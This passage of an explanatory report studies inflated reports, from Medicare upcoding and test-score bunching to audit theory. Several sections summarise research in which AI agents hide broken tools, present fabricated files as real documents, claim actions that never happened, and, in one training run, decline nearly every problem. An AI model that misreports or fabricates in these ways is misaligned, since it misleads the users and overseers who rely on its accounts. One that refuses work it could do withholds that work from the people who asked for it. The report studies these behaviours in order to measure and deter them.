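Another way to test an agent's honesty is to give it a task that it can't do. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, wrote 200 tasks of this kind and tried them on eleven models from 2025 or earlier. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. In the formal definition, Φ is 1 if the available evidence indicates that the agent achieved the user's goal g, and 0 if not. An agent deceives upward when

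Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where R is its final report and τ is the full record of what it did. In other words, the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. This is inflation on a scale with only two points, and like inflation it requires no evidence of intent.

In one set of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but its file-reading tool was broken. On average, the models answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases. In another set, the user asked the agent to download a document that didn't exist online and then do some work based on it. The models concealed the failed download in 60.7% of cases, and in 45.0% they wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the document.

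Fabricated files can mislead a user who tries to check an agent's report, because the folder contains a document with the right name. Guo and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting an agent as honest if either its reply or the file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but always labelled them as synthetic, so its fabrication rate on these tasks was zero. With the broken file reader, however, it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases.

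Some of the concealment came from how the researchers worded their requests. Many requests required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to explain that a file wouldn't open. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had concealed the most. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus failed to report the problem dropped from 87.5% to 47.5%, and the rates for the other two fell by 22.5 and 35 percentage points. Whoever assigns a task can therefore cause some misleading reports by giving the agent no place to record a failure.

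Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced the three models' concealment rates, from 64–83% to 25–50%. Such an instruction is easy to add, but an agent that conceals a quarter of its failures still needs checking.

### Pressure to report success

Two sets of tests from October 2026 compare the same agents with and without pressure. One of them, *DecepEval* (2026), found higher rates of deception under pressure in all three of its task types. In one test, the prompt warned the agent that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. With a neutral prompt, the agent truthfully reported that it had not delivered the work.

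Su's experiment left open whether describing incentives in a prompt leads models to claim more successes. DecepEval's results suggest that it can. However, some of DecepEval's prompts also urged the agent to report success, so the agents may partly have been following an instruction.

*AgentDecept* (2026) covers nine models and 477 situations with added pressure, each paired with a version without the pressure. Deceptive reports were concentrated in situations where someone in authority had issued a directive or where tools and files were corrupted. Longer tasks did not consistently lead to more deception, so a task's length is probably a poor guide to how carefully a user should check the work.

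### Failed tasks that agents call successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied feasible tasks that the agent failed. The data came from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. *False success* means that the agent's closing message says it completed an action, such as a refund, that never happened.

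The eight families of models failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 failures matched this sorting in 91.5% of cases. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed shop tasks, but only 3% of failed telephone tasks.

In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect the state of the system, so a false claim would soon be obvious. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them. But only one of the three businesses worked this way, so the difference could also come from something else about the telephone tasks. Advani says more such settings are needed to establish the cause.

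Advani found a higher rate, 75.8%, in AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps and has them record "success" or "fail" in a database. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure also covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a result, and it excludes two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished.

Agents that failed were more likely to claim success on easier tasks. False claims could still be most common on hard tasks, as predicted earlier, because that prediction concerned all attempts, while Advani's rate covers only failures. Suppose agents fail 10% of easy tasks and claim success in 60% of those failures, while they fail 50% of hard tasks and claim success in 40% of those failures. False claims then make up 6% of attempts at easy tasks and 20% of attempts at hard ones.

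Advani also asked other AI models to pick out the false successes. A common measure of such detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No AI judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple program that counts words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, because Advani had trained it on examples with known outcomes.

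This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on an AI judge to decide whether an agent told the truth. It applies less to OverclaimBench, because Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files the agent had not touched, whereas the judges in Advani's study had to determine on their own whether the task had succeeded.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

These studies give very different rates partly because they count different things:

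| Research | What counts as a misleading report | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim of a complete review, or an undisclosed gap | Reviews that left a file untouched | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | No mention that the file could not be read | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | A sample of work reports | 37.2% |
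| Advani | A claim of an action that never happened | Failed customer-service tasks | 35.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | A misstatement about the state of the work | Problems that developers objected to | 22.6% |

The same number of false reports can look large or small depending on the denominator. The 616 false successes that Advani found on tau2-bench are 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all attempts. If every successful agent also claimed success, they are 7.0% of claimed successes, which is the gaming rate. A company needs the 7.0% to decide whether to believe an agent that reports a refund, and the 35.6% to know how often its agents claim success when they have failed.

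The share of success claims that are false also depends heavily on how often agents succeed. Suppose two agents both claim success in 36% of their failures and all of their successes. If one succeeds at 82% of its tasks and the other at 30%, about 7% of the first agent's claims are false and about 46% of the second's. The two agents are equally honest about failure, but a user who trusts the weaker agent's claims as much as the stronger agent's will often be wrong.

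The researchers also compared the reports with different kinds of evidence. An agent can describe its actions accurately and still fail, for instance because its repair doesn't work. If it reported that the problem was solved, that would be a false success, but a report that merely listed its actions would not be an overclaim. OverclaimBench would detect the false success only if the agent also misdescribed its actions. An agent may also deliver a working program but claim to have run tests that it never ran, which a check of the finished program would miss.

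These figures show that agents that fall short often don't say so. This holds for reviews, blocked tasks and customer service, and for models from several developers. But a buyer can't use the figures to rank models across studies or to predict an error rate in a new job. To estimate that rate, the buyer would have to check a sample of reports from its own work.

### Developers who choose which score to publish

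Customers and investors judge AI developers partly by their models' test scores, and a developer often decides which tests to run and which results to publish. It can therefore give a misleading impression even if every number it publishes is accurate.

Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

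Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck, such as which visitors happened to vote. If the luck is normally distributed and independent for each version, the best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the versions' true quality. The figure is 0.56 for the better of two and about 2.0 for the best of 27.

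Suppose that a model's true score is 1,300 and that luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score can expect to publish about 1,315. If visitors voted on that version again, its new score would on average be 1,300. A rival that tests only one model, with a true score of 1,310, can expect to publish 1,310 and will usually rank lower, even though its model is better.

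In practice, the versions of a model differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real benefit. If true quality and luck each vary between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck. Testing several versions and releasing the best is sensible engineering, but the developer needs a fresh test to find out how good that version is.

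A developer that tests several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score resembles an insurer that searches patients' records only for missing diagnoses. The added diagnoses may all be true and the votes may all be sincere, but both the insurer and the developer have chosen which facts the principal sees. An auditor who checked the published score against the votes would find nothing wrong, and would need to know how many other versions the developer had tested to detect the inflation.

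Private testing on Chatbot Arena can also help a developer by giving it more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing proportions of Chatbot Arena data, and its win rate on a related set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a model has become better at answering the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask, which may not be what other users need.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of those models less often than its rivals. They disclose this in the paper. Their motives don't change the effect of choosing the best score, which follows from arithmetic. They mainly recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests. They also suggest limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. Choosing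 the best of three would still add about 0.85 standard deviations to the score, and a developer could test several batches in turn, so the limit would work best with full publication.

### The conditions behind a true score

A developer can also affect how good a model looks by choosing the test conditions. One of these is the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 95% with one its developer designed for it.

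Both scores are true. The 95% shows how well the model can do with software suited to it, which may be what the developer's customers want to know. The 60% is better for comparing it with other models that used the standard harness. Someone who compared the 95% with a rival's score from the standard harness would credit the model with 35 points that came from the change of harness. If the developer published only the 95%, readers would have no way to know this.

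For OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues ran each of the eight proprietary models in its developer's own software, to test the models as people really use them. Their figures for those models therefore describe the model and its software together. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the public leaderboard was the one that the developer offered to customers.

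### Developers' assessments of their own models

Developers also describe their models' behaviour in system cards, which accompany a release. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect much better behaviour than he saw. He attributed part of the difference to his unusual tasks and part to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measurements and internal experience, and thought that commercial incentives might also play a role. Redwood Research published this as his impression, and he did not test the explanations separately. Smyth and colleagues note that later Anthropic system cards include measurements of false completion claims.

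A developer could also use its own models as judges. For example, a company could have its models rate how much of its research its AI agents lead, which would make its technology both the judge and the thing being measured.

If the company discloses this, readers can treat the figure with caution, but they still won't know the size or direction of any error. The rating models might exaggerate the agents' part in the work because they read the agents' own confident reports. Readers also can't infer the direction of the error from the company's interests, because a high figure could attract investors but also alarm regulators.

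A change in such a figure may be more reliable than the figure itself. Suppose the share rises from 5% to 25% in six months. If the rating models overrated the work equally at both times, that alone couldn't produce the rise. But if the agents' write-ups became more persuasive, the ratings could have risen faster than the agents' real contribution. People who had not seen the models' ratings could test this by rating a sample of the same work from both dates.

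## Estimating how much of a reported gain is inflated

A principal can rarely check every report, so it has to estimate inflation from a sample or from patterns in the data. Rechecking a random sample gives the most reliable estimate. Methods based on patterns require stronger assumptions about what honest reports would look like.

### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose an AI agent claims 5,000 successes. Its developer picks 200 of them at random, checks the work and finds that 46 of the claims are false. The estimated gaming rate is 46/200, or 23%, with a standard error of

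√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200) ≈ 0.03.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 17% to 29%, and about 3,850 of the 5,000 claims are true, give or take 290. The precision depends on the number of checks and very little on the number of claims, so 200 checks would work about as well for 500,000 claims. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many checks.

This method assumes only that every claim was equally likely to be picked and that the recheck is correct. It doesn't require a theory of why the agent makes false claims. If the developer's tests catch only 70% of false claims and never reject a true one, a 23% failure rate means that about 33% of the claims are false. In health care, even a perfect recheck of medical records counts diagnoses that the records don't support, some of which may be true.

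A developer that checks only suspicious claims can't estimate what share of all claims are false. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 5,000 claims, the developer checks 200 of those, and 120 are false. This implies that about 300 of the 500 are false, but the developer knows nothing about the other 4,500, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The developer can still concentrate on suspicious claims if it also checks a random sample of the rest. If 60% of the flagged claims and 19% of the others prove false, the overall rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 19%, or about 23%.

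To estimate how much of a gain is inflated, the developer also needs to recheck a sample of claims from before the gain. Suppose the agent's previous version claimed 4,000 successes on the same tasks, and 20 of 200 rechecked claims were false, so it had about 3,600 real successes. The reported gain is 1,000 and the estimated real gain is 250, so about three quarters of the reported gain is false. But the errors in the two estimates combine, and the 95% interval for the real gain runs from a loss of about 90 to a gain of about 590. With 800 checks of each version, the interval would run from a gain of about 80 to a gain of about 420. A sample large enough to show that many claims are false may therefore be too small to show whether the agent has improved.

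### Comparing reports under different incentives

When nobody can check the outcomes, researchers can estimate inflation by comparing reports from parties that gain by inflating them with reports from parties that don't. Africa and Ting did this with self-graded models, and Geruso and Layton with Medicare plans.

The difference between the two sets of reports equals the extra inflation only if the incentive didn't change the actual outcome. For example, an agent that earns more for each reported success may both work harder and make more false claims.

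MedPAC uses a comparison of this kind to estimate how much more Medicare spends on members of private plans than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Its estimate for 2026 is 14%, or $76 billion out of total payments of $615 billion. The estimate has three parts:

| Part of the estimate | Effect on payments, relative to traditional Medicare | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payments compared with traditional Medicare's spending on people with the same risk scores in the same counties | 1% lower | −$3 billion |
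| Favourable selection | 11% higher | $57 billion |
| Coding intensity, after the government's deduction | 4% higher | $22 billion |
| Total | 14% higher | $76 billion |

*Favourable selection* means that private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. The government pays a plan the same amount for two people with the same diagnoses, even if one of them rarely sees a doctor, so the plan gains if it mostly attracts people who rarely seek care. Estimates of selection start from what people cost in traditional Medicare before they switched to a private plan. Selection increases payments even if every diagnosis is accurate, so anyone who attributes the whole $76 billion to upcoding exaggerates the coding estimate more than threefold.

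For coding, MedPAC uses the *demographic estimate of coding intensity*, or DECI. It compares average risk scores in private plans and traditional Medicare, then adjusts for the difference that one would expect from the members' demographic characteristics alone:

DECI = (private score / traditional score) ÷ (private demographic score / traditional demographic score).

Suppose the average risk score is 1.10 in private plans and 1.02 in traditional Medicare, while the scores based only on demographics are 0.98 and 1.00. Private members' full scores are about 8% higher, although their demographic scores are 2% lower. DECI is therefore 1.10, which means an estimated 10% difference due to coding.

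MedPAC projects a 10.3% difference for 2026. The government deducts 5.9% from private plans' scores, which leaves them about 4% too high (1.103 × 0.941 ≈ 1.038). Removing the whole difference would require a 9.3% deduction (10.3/110.3).

The method assumes that people in private plans and traditional Medicare are equally ill once it adjusts for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and residence in an institution. In the example, coding would account for about 13% instead of 10% if private members were 3% healthier than assumed, and about 7% if they were 3% sicker. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate includes all extra coding, and MedPAC says the available data often can't separate fuller recording from fraud.

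### The dispute over MedPAC's estimate

Estimates of the effect of coding depend on which payment formula they assume. According to Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), MedPAC and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, both estimated the effect at 10% for 2022 under the formula then in use. CMS officials also calculated that it would have been 1.5–2% that year if a newer formula, designed to limit the effect of coding, had already been fully in force. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites this much lower figure.

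MedPAC's 4% estimate for 2026 uses the newer formula and allows for growth in coding since 2022. Growth of a little over half a percentage point a year would reconcile it with the CMS figure. The two estimates are therefore broadly consistent, but that doesn't confirm either, because both rely on DECI and would share any error in its main assumption.

Buck also cites a report by the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, which found that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of 2024 overpayments. A better method can legitimately produce a different answer, but a change this large shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The estimate has also fallen, from a projected 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026. MedPAC attributes the drop mainly to the newer payment formula and to data showing slower growth in private plans' risk scores.

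Studies supported by the insurers' trade group AHIP question the comparison. One, by the data company Inovalon, matched 10,287 people who joined private plans around their 65th birthday with 35,243 people in traditional Medicare. It concluded that private plans attract costlier members and reduce Medicare's spending. Health Affairs Forefront replies that recent retirees who were insured for three years before turning 65 don't represent all 35.5 million private plan members. It adds that another Inovalon study of new retirees found more favourable selection than MedPAC does.

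FTI Consulting objected that MedPAC uses traditional Medicare's data, rather than private plans' own records of care, to estimate what members of private plans would cost. Health Affairs Forefront answers that those records are too incomplete for the purpose. Insurers also submit the records themselves, so using them would make the estimate of inflation depend on another self-report. FTI also criticised MedPAC for omitting people with kidney failure, whom MedPAC first included in its 2026 report.

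Steven Lieberman and Paul Ginsburg, who wrote the reply, are not neutral. Ginsburg is a former vice-chair of MedPAC, and FTI had criticised their research. But anyone can check their point about the two payment formulas by looking at which formula each estimate used. Insurers also argue that members receive valuable extra benefits. Those benefits matter to whether the extra spending is worthwhile, but not to how much of it comes from coding.

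### Bunching just above a threshold

Inflation can leave a visible pattern when a small increase in the reported value brings a large reward. If 65 is the pass mark, a teacher has a strong reason to raise a 64 but little reason to raise a 50 or an 80. Scores then *bunch*, with too few just below the pass mark and too many at or just above it.

Suppose the rest of the distribution suggests that about 1,000 pupils should receive each mark from 63 to 66:

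| Mark | Expected pupils | Reported pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 66 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

About 900 fewer pupils than expected scored below the pass mark, and 900 more than expected scored above it. So roughly 31% of the 2,900 reported scores of 65 or 66 are inflated. The share among all passing pupils would be much lower, because teachers had no reason to change most of the higher marks. The method estimates how many scores teachers raised, but it doesn't identify which ones.

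In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee and colleagues report this pattern in New York's Regents exams, which pupils take to qualify for a high-school diploma. Teachers once scored the exams for their own schools. The researchers found systematic manipulation of scores just below important cutoffs, which ended after reforms to the scoring. That change strengthens the evidence, because the way an exam converts points into a final score can also make the distribution of marks uneven.

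The main assumption behind bunching estimates is that honest scores would be spread smoothly across the threshold. This is reasonable for an exam, where few pupils can aim for exactly 65, but less so for a hospital that sees it is just short of a bonus and makes a real improvement in the last month of the year. Bunching also misses inflation that affects every score equally, and it is little use for Medicare risk scores, because each added category raises the payment and there is no threshold to reach.

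### Ranking parties when nobody sees the outcome

An auditor with a limited budget may only need to know which parties to check first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, developed a way to rank parties by their tendency to game without observing the true outcomes. In their model, party p has a true diagnosis rate d*_p and reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ_p · c(d − d*_p).

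R is the reward, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ_p measures how strongly the party avoids gaming. λ_p plays the same role as k in the lying-cost formula, so a party with a lower λ_p inflates more.

Reported rates alone aren't enough to determine λ. If R(d) = d and c(x) = x², a party exaggerates by 1/(2λ). An insurer that reports diabetes in 10% of its members could then have a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10, or a true rate of 9% and a λ of 50.

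Ranking insurers by their reported rates can also give the wrong order for how much they inflate. In an example from the paper, one insurer has a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10, so it reports 10%. Another has a true rate of 12% and a λ of 30, so it reports about 14%. The second insurer reports the higher rate but inflates it by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating what each insurer would report about the same patients. If both insurers had members with a true rate of 12%, the first would report 17% and the second about 14%, which puts them in the right order. In practice, a statistical model learns how often each insurer records a diagnosis for patients with given characteristics, then predicts what a different insurer would report for those patients.

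This works only if the data include every characteristic that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and the chance of a diagnosis. The insurers must also have some similar patients, face the same payment formula and have costs of exaggeration that differ only in λ. The most doubtful assumption is that gaming explains all the remaining differences. For example, an insurer whose doctors are better at finding real diabetes would rank as a worse offender.

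Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from 20 parties, and they knew how prone each one was to gaming. When the parties served very different populations, auditing the seven that the method ranked highest caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A method that looks for unusual records caught 52%, and choosing at random would catch 35%. When the parties served similar populations, the new method lost its advantage. The simulation also favoured the method by satisfying all its causal assumptions.

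The test on real data is much weaker. The researchers ranked American states, not insurers, by how readily diabetes was diagnosed in a sample of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. States that ranked higher for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The strongest had a p-value of 0.036, and the researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics. Even if none of these were related to the ranking, about five would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

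### Separating false reports from real change

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gaming rate, which is the share of reported diagnoses that are false. The method relies on the fact that a false diagnosis can't make a patient ill, though it can raise a payment.

Suppose that where nobody has a reason to exaggerate, people with a certain illness are 20 percentage points more likely to die within the year than similar people without it. Among an insurer's members, those with the diagnosis are only 16 points more likely to die than similar members without it. The difference would shrink by this much if one in five of the diagnosed members were actually healthy, so the estimated gaming rate is (20 − 16)/20, or 20%.

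The full formula allows the illness to have different effects on different people:

gaming rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′.

Here τ is the difference in deaths between the insurer's members with and without the diagnosis, after adjusting for their other characteristics. The researchers use the trustworthy data to predict the illness's effect on members with the diagnosis (τ′) and on those without it (δ′). The formula needs δ′ because members with a false diagnosis don't have the illness.

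If an insurer's members really become healthier or sicker, the number of true diagnoses changes, but the effect of having the illness may stay the same. The method can therefore separate false reports from real change, which a simple comparison of diagnosis rates can't do. In simulations of loan applicants who lied about having a job, it recovered the true rate of lying however much real employment changed.

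Zapzalka and colleagues then applied the method to 166,539 people who switched from traditional Medicare to private plans in 2019, comparing their mortality that year with that of 868,255 people who stayed. They adjusted for diagnoses from 2018, when everyone was still in traditional Medicare and private insurers couldn't have altered the codes.

| Diagnosis | Raises payments? | Estimated share that are false | 95% interval |
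|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of cancer, or acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Delirium and brain dysfunction | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |

The last two diagnoses are a check on the method. Insurers gain nothing by inventing them, so their estimates should be close to zero, and they are. Eight diagnoses that raise payments met the researchers' criteria, and four of them had estimates clearly above zero. The method works poorly for mild illnesses because they have little effect on deaths, and dividing by a small effect makes the estimate very imprecise.

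The method would also fail if a true diagnosis raised the risk of death by a different amount in private plans. Better treatment could reduce the extra risk from 20 points to 16, and the formula would then give a false-diagnosis rate of 20% even if every diagnosis were true. The same could happen if private plans found milder cases that traditional Medicare missed, which insurers say they do.

Timing may also matter, because the diagnoses and deaths come from the same year. If an insurer finds illnesses through visits late in the year, only people who survive until then can receive those diagnoses, so true diagnoses would seem less deadly than they are. The check with unpaid diagnoses might not reveal this problem, because insurers have less reason to look for those diagnoses.

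### Tracking when diagnoses first appear

An average risk score can hide a sudden rise in one diagnosis. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) proposes measuring how soon and how often new diagnoses appear during a year. Suppose a private plan has newly recorded a heart-rhythm disorder in 5% of its members after three months, 10% after six and 15% after nine. By the end of the year, the diagnosis has been on record for an average of 3 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.9 months per member. If the figures in traditional Medicare are 1%, 2% and 3%, the average there is 0.18 months. The difference is 0.72 months, and it would be larger if the private plan recorded the diagnosis for more people or recorded it earlier.

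Treating this difference as possible upcoding assumes that the disorder would otherwise appear equally often and equally early in both groups. The difference could also arise because the private plan's members are sicker or see a doctor sooner. Omissions in traditional Medicare's records are another problem, because a lifelong illness may appear one year and not the next. Enache and Rose estimate the share of diagnoses that disappear this way and offer an optional correction.

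They tested the method only on simulated data, with a million people in each group and two diagnoses that private plans upcoded. The new measure rose as upcoding increased and changed little when traditional Medicare omitted up to 15% of diagnoses. A simplified version of DECI, based on the average number of diagnoses per person, barely responded to upcoding in two of 115 categories but rose with the omissions. This is a reason not to interpret DECI as a measure of false coding, though the simplified version lacked the payment weights and demographic adjustment that MedPAC uses.

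The optional correction looks unsuitable for uncommon illnesses. If traditional Medicare omits 10% of diagnoses and records a new illness in 4% of people, the true rate is about 4.4%. The correction instead adds 10 percentage points and gives 14%, which could hide real upcoding by private plans.

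## Checking reports and penalising false ones

When a principal checks some reports, a party thinking of inflating one has to weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and his reasoning gives a simple rule for how many reports to check.

### How many reports to check

Suppose a false claim earns w dollars if nobody checks it. If the principal audits the claim, the party loses the payment and pays a fine of F dollars. When the chance of an audit is p, a false claim is worth on average

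(1 − p)·w − p·F.

Admitting failure earns nothing, so lying pays only while this figure is above zero. It stops paying once

p > w / (w + F).

With a bonus of $100 and a fine of $300, the principal has to audit more than 25% of claims to make false ones unprofitable. Without a fine, the threshold is 100%, because a party caught making a false claim only has to return the bonus and so loses nothing by trying.

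The rule assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim. If audits catch only 60% of the false claims they examine, the principal must audit about 42% of claims to achieve the same effect.

A principal could save money on audits by raising the fine to $9,900 and auditing only 1% of claims, but a small clinic may be unable to pay such a fine, and auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5% of the true claims they examine, then with 25% audits and a $300 fine, a truthful party loses an average of 0.25 × 0.05 × $400 = $5 per claim. With 1% audits and a $9,900 fine, the average loss is the same, but it comes as a $10,000 loss on one claim in 2,000. A clinic facing that risk might stop recording diagnoses that are true but hard to document.

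In GRPO training, huge penalties usually can't make up for rare audits, although the combination can look attractive to a developer because an AI model in training can't go bankrupt. GRPO compares a group of answers with their average and usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, one penalised answer can then count as at most about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty. Raising the fine from $300 to $9,900 therefore adds little to the training signal, while cutting audits from 25% to 1% would reduce the share of groups with at least one audited claim from 90% to 8%.

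### Which reports to check

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) explains why a principal needs to check only certain reports. In *costly state verification*, one party knows the outcome and the other can learn it only by paying for a check.

Townsend's model explains the form of an ordinary loan. Suppose a borrower owes $100 and only the borrower knows how much the business earned. If the borrower reports earning at least $100, the borrower pays the full debt, so the lender doesn't need to check whether the business earned $100 or $500. If the borrower reports earning $60 and wants to pay less, the lender checks before agreeing. More generally, all the reports that the principal leaves unchecked must lead to the same payment, or the reporting party would always choose the most profitable one.

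When an agent earns a bonus for success, the principal should check claims of success but doesn't need to check admissions of failure. If a truthful agent claims success on 40 of 100 tasks, the principal has only those 40 to check. In Townsend's basic model, the principal checks a given report either always or never, but Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that checking at random generally works better. With the 25% threshold, checking about ten of the 40 claims at random would be enough.

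Sometimes people gain by leaving something out of a report. A nursing home benefits from not reporting a resident's fall, and an inspector who checked only reported falls would miss the omission. The inspector would have to start with the homes that report few falls, or with hospital bills for broken hips.

A successful audit programme can also undermine itself. If the audits deter all false claims, they find nothing, and the principal is tempted to save money by ending them. Becker's rule doesn't cover this because it assumes a fixed audit rate.

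### When the auditor responds too

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) models a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check them. Both respond to rewards. The solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and loses G if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains C for catching a bad answer, and loses E for challenging a good one and A for every audit.

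If the solver is honest with probability h, an audit is worth (1 − h)·C − h·E − A to the auditor. If the auditor checks with probability p, a bad answer is worth Ω − p·G to the solver. Setting both to zero gives the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

h* = (C − A) / (C + E)

p* = Ω / G.

No other combination lasts. If the solver were honest more often than h*, audits would lose money, so the auditor would stop checking and the solver would then gain by being dishonest. If the auditor checked more often than p*, the solver would become fully honest and the auditor would have no reason to check.

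Suppose a false answer gains the solver 100 and a caught one costs it 400, made up of the lost bonus and a fine of 300. The audit rate is then 25%, the same as Becker's threshold. Suppose also that the auditor earns 50 for a catch, loses 10 for a false alarm and pays 5 per audit. The solver is honest 75% of the time. The effects of changing one number at a time are as follows:

| Change | Audit rate | Honest answers |
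|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% |
| Raise the fine from 300 to 700 | 12.5% | 75% |
| Raise the reward for a catch from 50 to 100 | 25% | 86% |
| Raise the cost of an audit from 5 to 20 | 25% | 50% |

A larger fine halves the number of audits but doesn't change honesty, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The fine makes cheating less attractive, so the auditor can check less often until cheating is as tempting as before. Political scientists had long known this result as the "paradox of penalties", and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as new.

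Penalties work better in practice than the formula implies. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders also responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The paradox disappears if the principal can commit to an audit rate and maintain it even when audits find nothing. A principal that can't trust itself to keep to the rate may hire a supervisor with separate rewards, but the supervisor might collude with the party it is supposed to check.

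### Training a solver and an auditor together

Models in training adjust gradually, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the models' behaviour may not settle at the equilibrium. They therefore tried changing the rewards during training. Their solver and auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or declined to challenge the program.

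After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently led to good results on separate problems. It gave a correct and unchallenged program 1 point, a caught bug 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected bug −1. The researchers call a wrong program a hallucination if the solver submits it instead of declining, and they report hallucinations as a share of all its responses, including those that decline the task:

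| Training method | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, with one detailed reward table | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, with changing rewards | 28.6% |

The changing rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% relative to the best of the other trained systems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

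The run with one detailed reward table failed as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor had less to gain from looking for bugs. Around the middle of training, it left 99.7% of programs unchallenged, and undetected bugs became the main problem.

Much of the improvement under changing rewards came from the solver declining difficult tasks. These were usually tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the LiveCodeBench tasks it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% across all tasks. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the solver trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it scored lower there than the untrained model on a version of the researchers' own points system. Whether this is progress depends on how much worse a wrong program is for the user than no program.

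Rewarding a model for declining problems can easily make it decline too many. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for declining, it declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and every LiveCodeBench problem.

The main comparison used one training run per method with one small model, so luck could explain some of the difference. The researchers also used reliable tests to assign rewards during training. A principal with such tests can grade the programs directly, and it needs an auditor most when it doesn't have them. For those cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose, but did not try, having a trusted judge examine every answer the auditor challenges and a random share of the rest. An auditor that never challenged anything could then still lose points for the errors it let through.

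### Combining several checks

A principal can also run several imperfect checks on the same report. Su claims that this limits the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false. If check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, and the K checks are independent, the claimed limit is

gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

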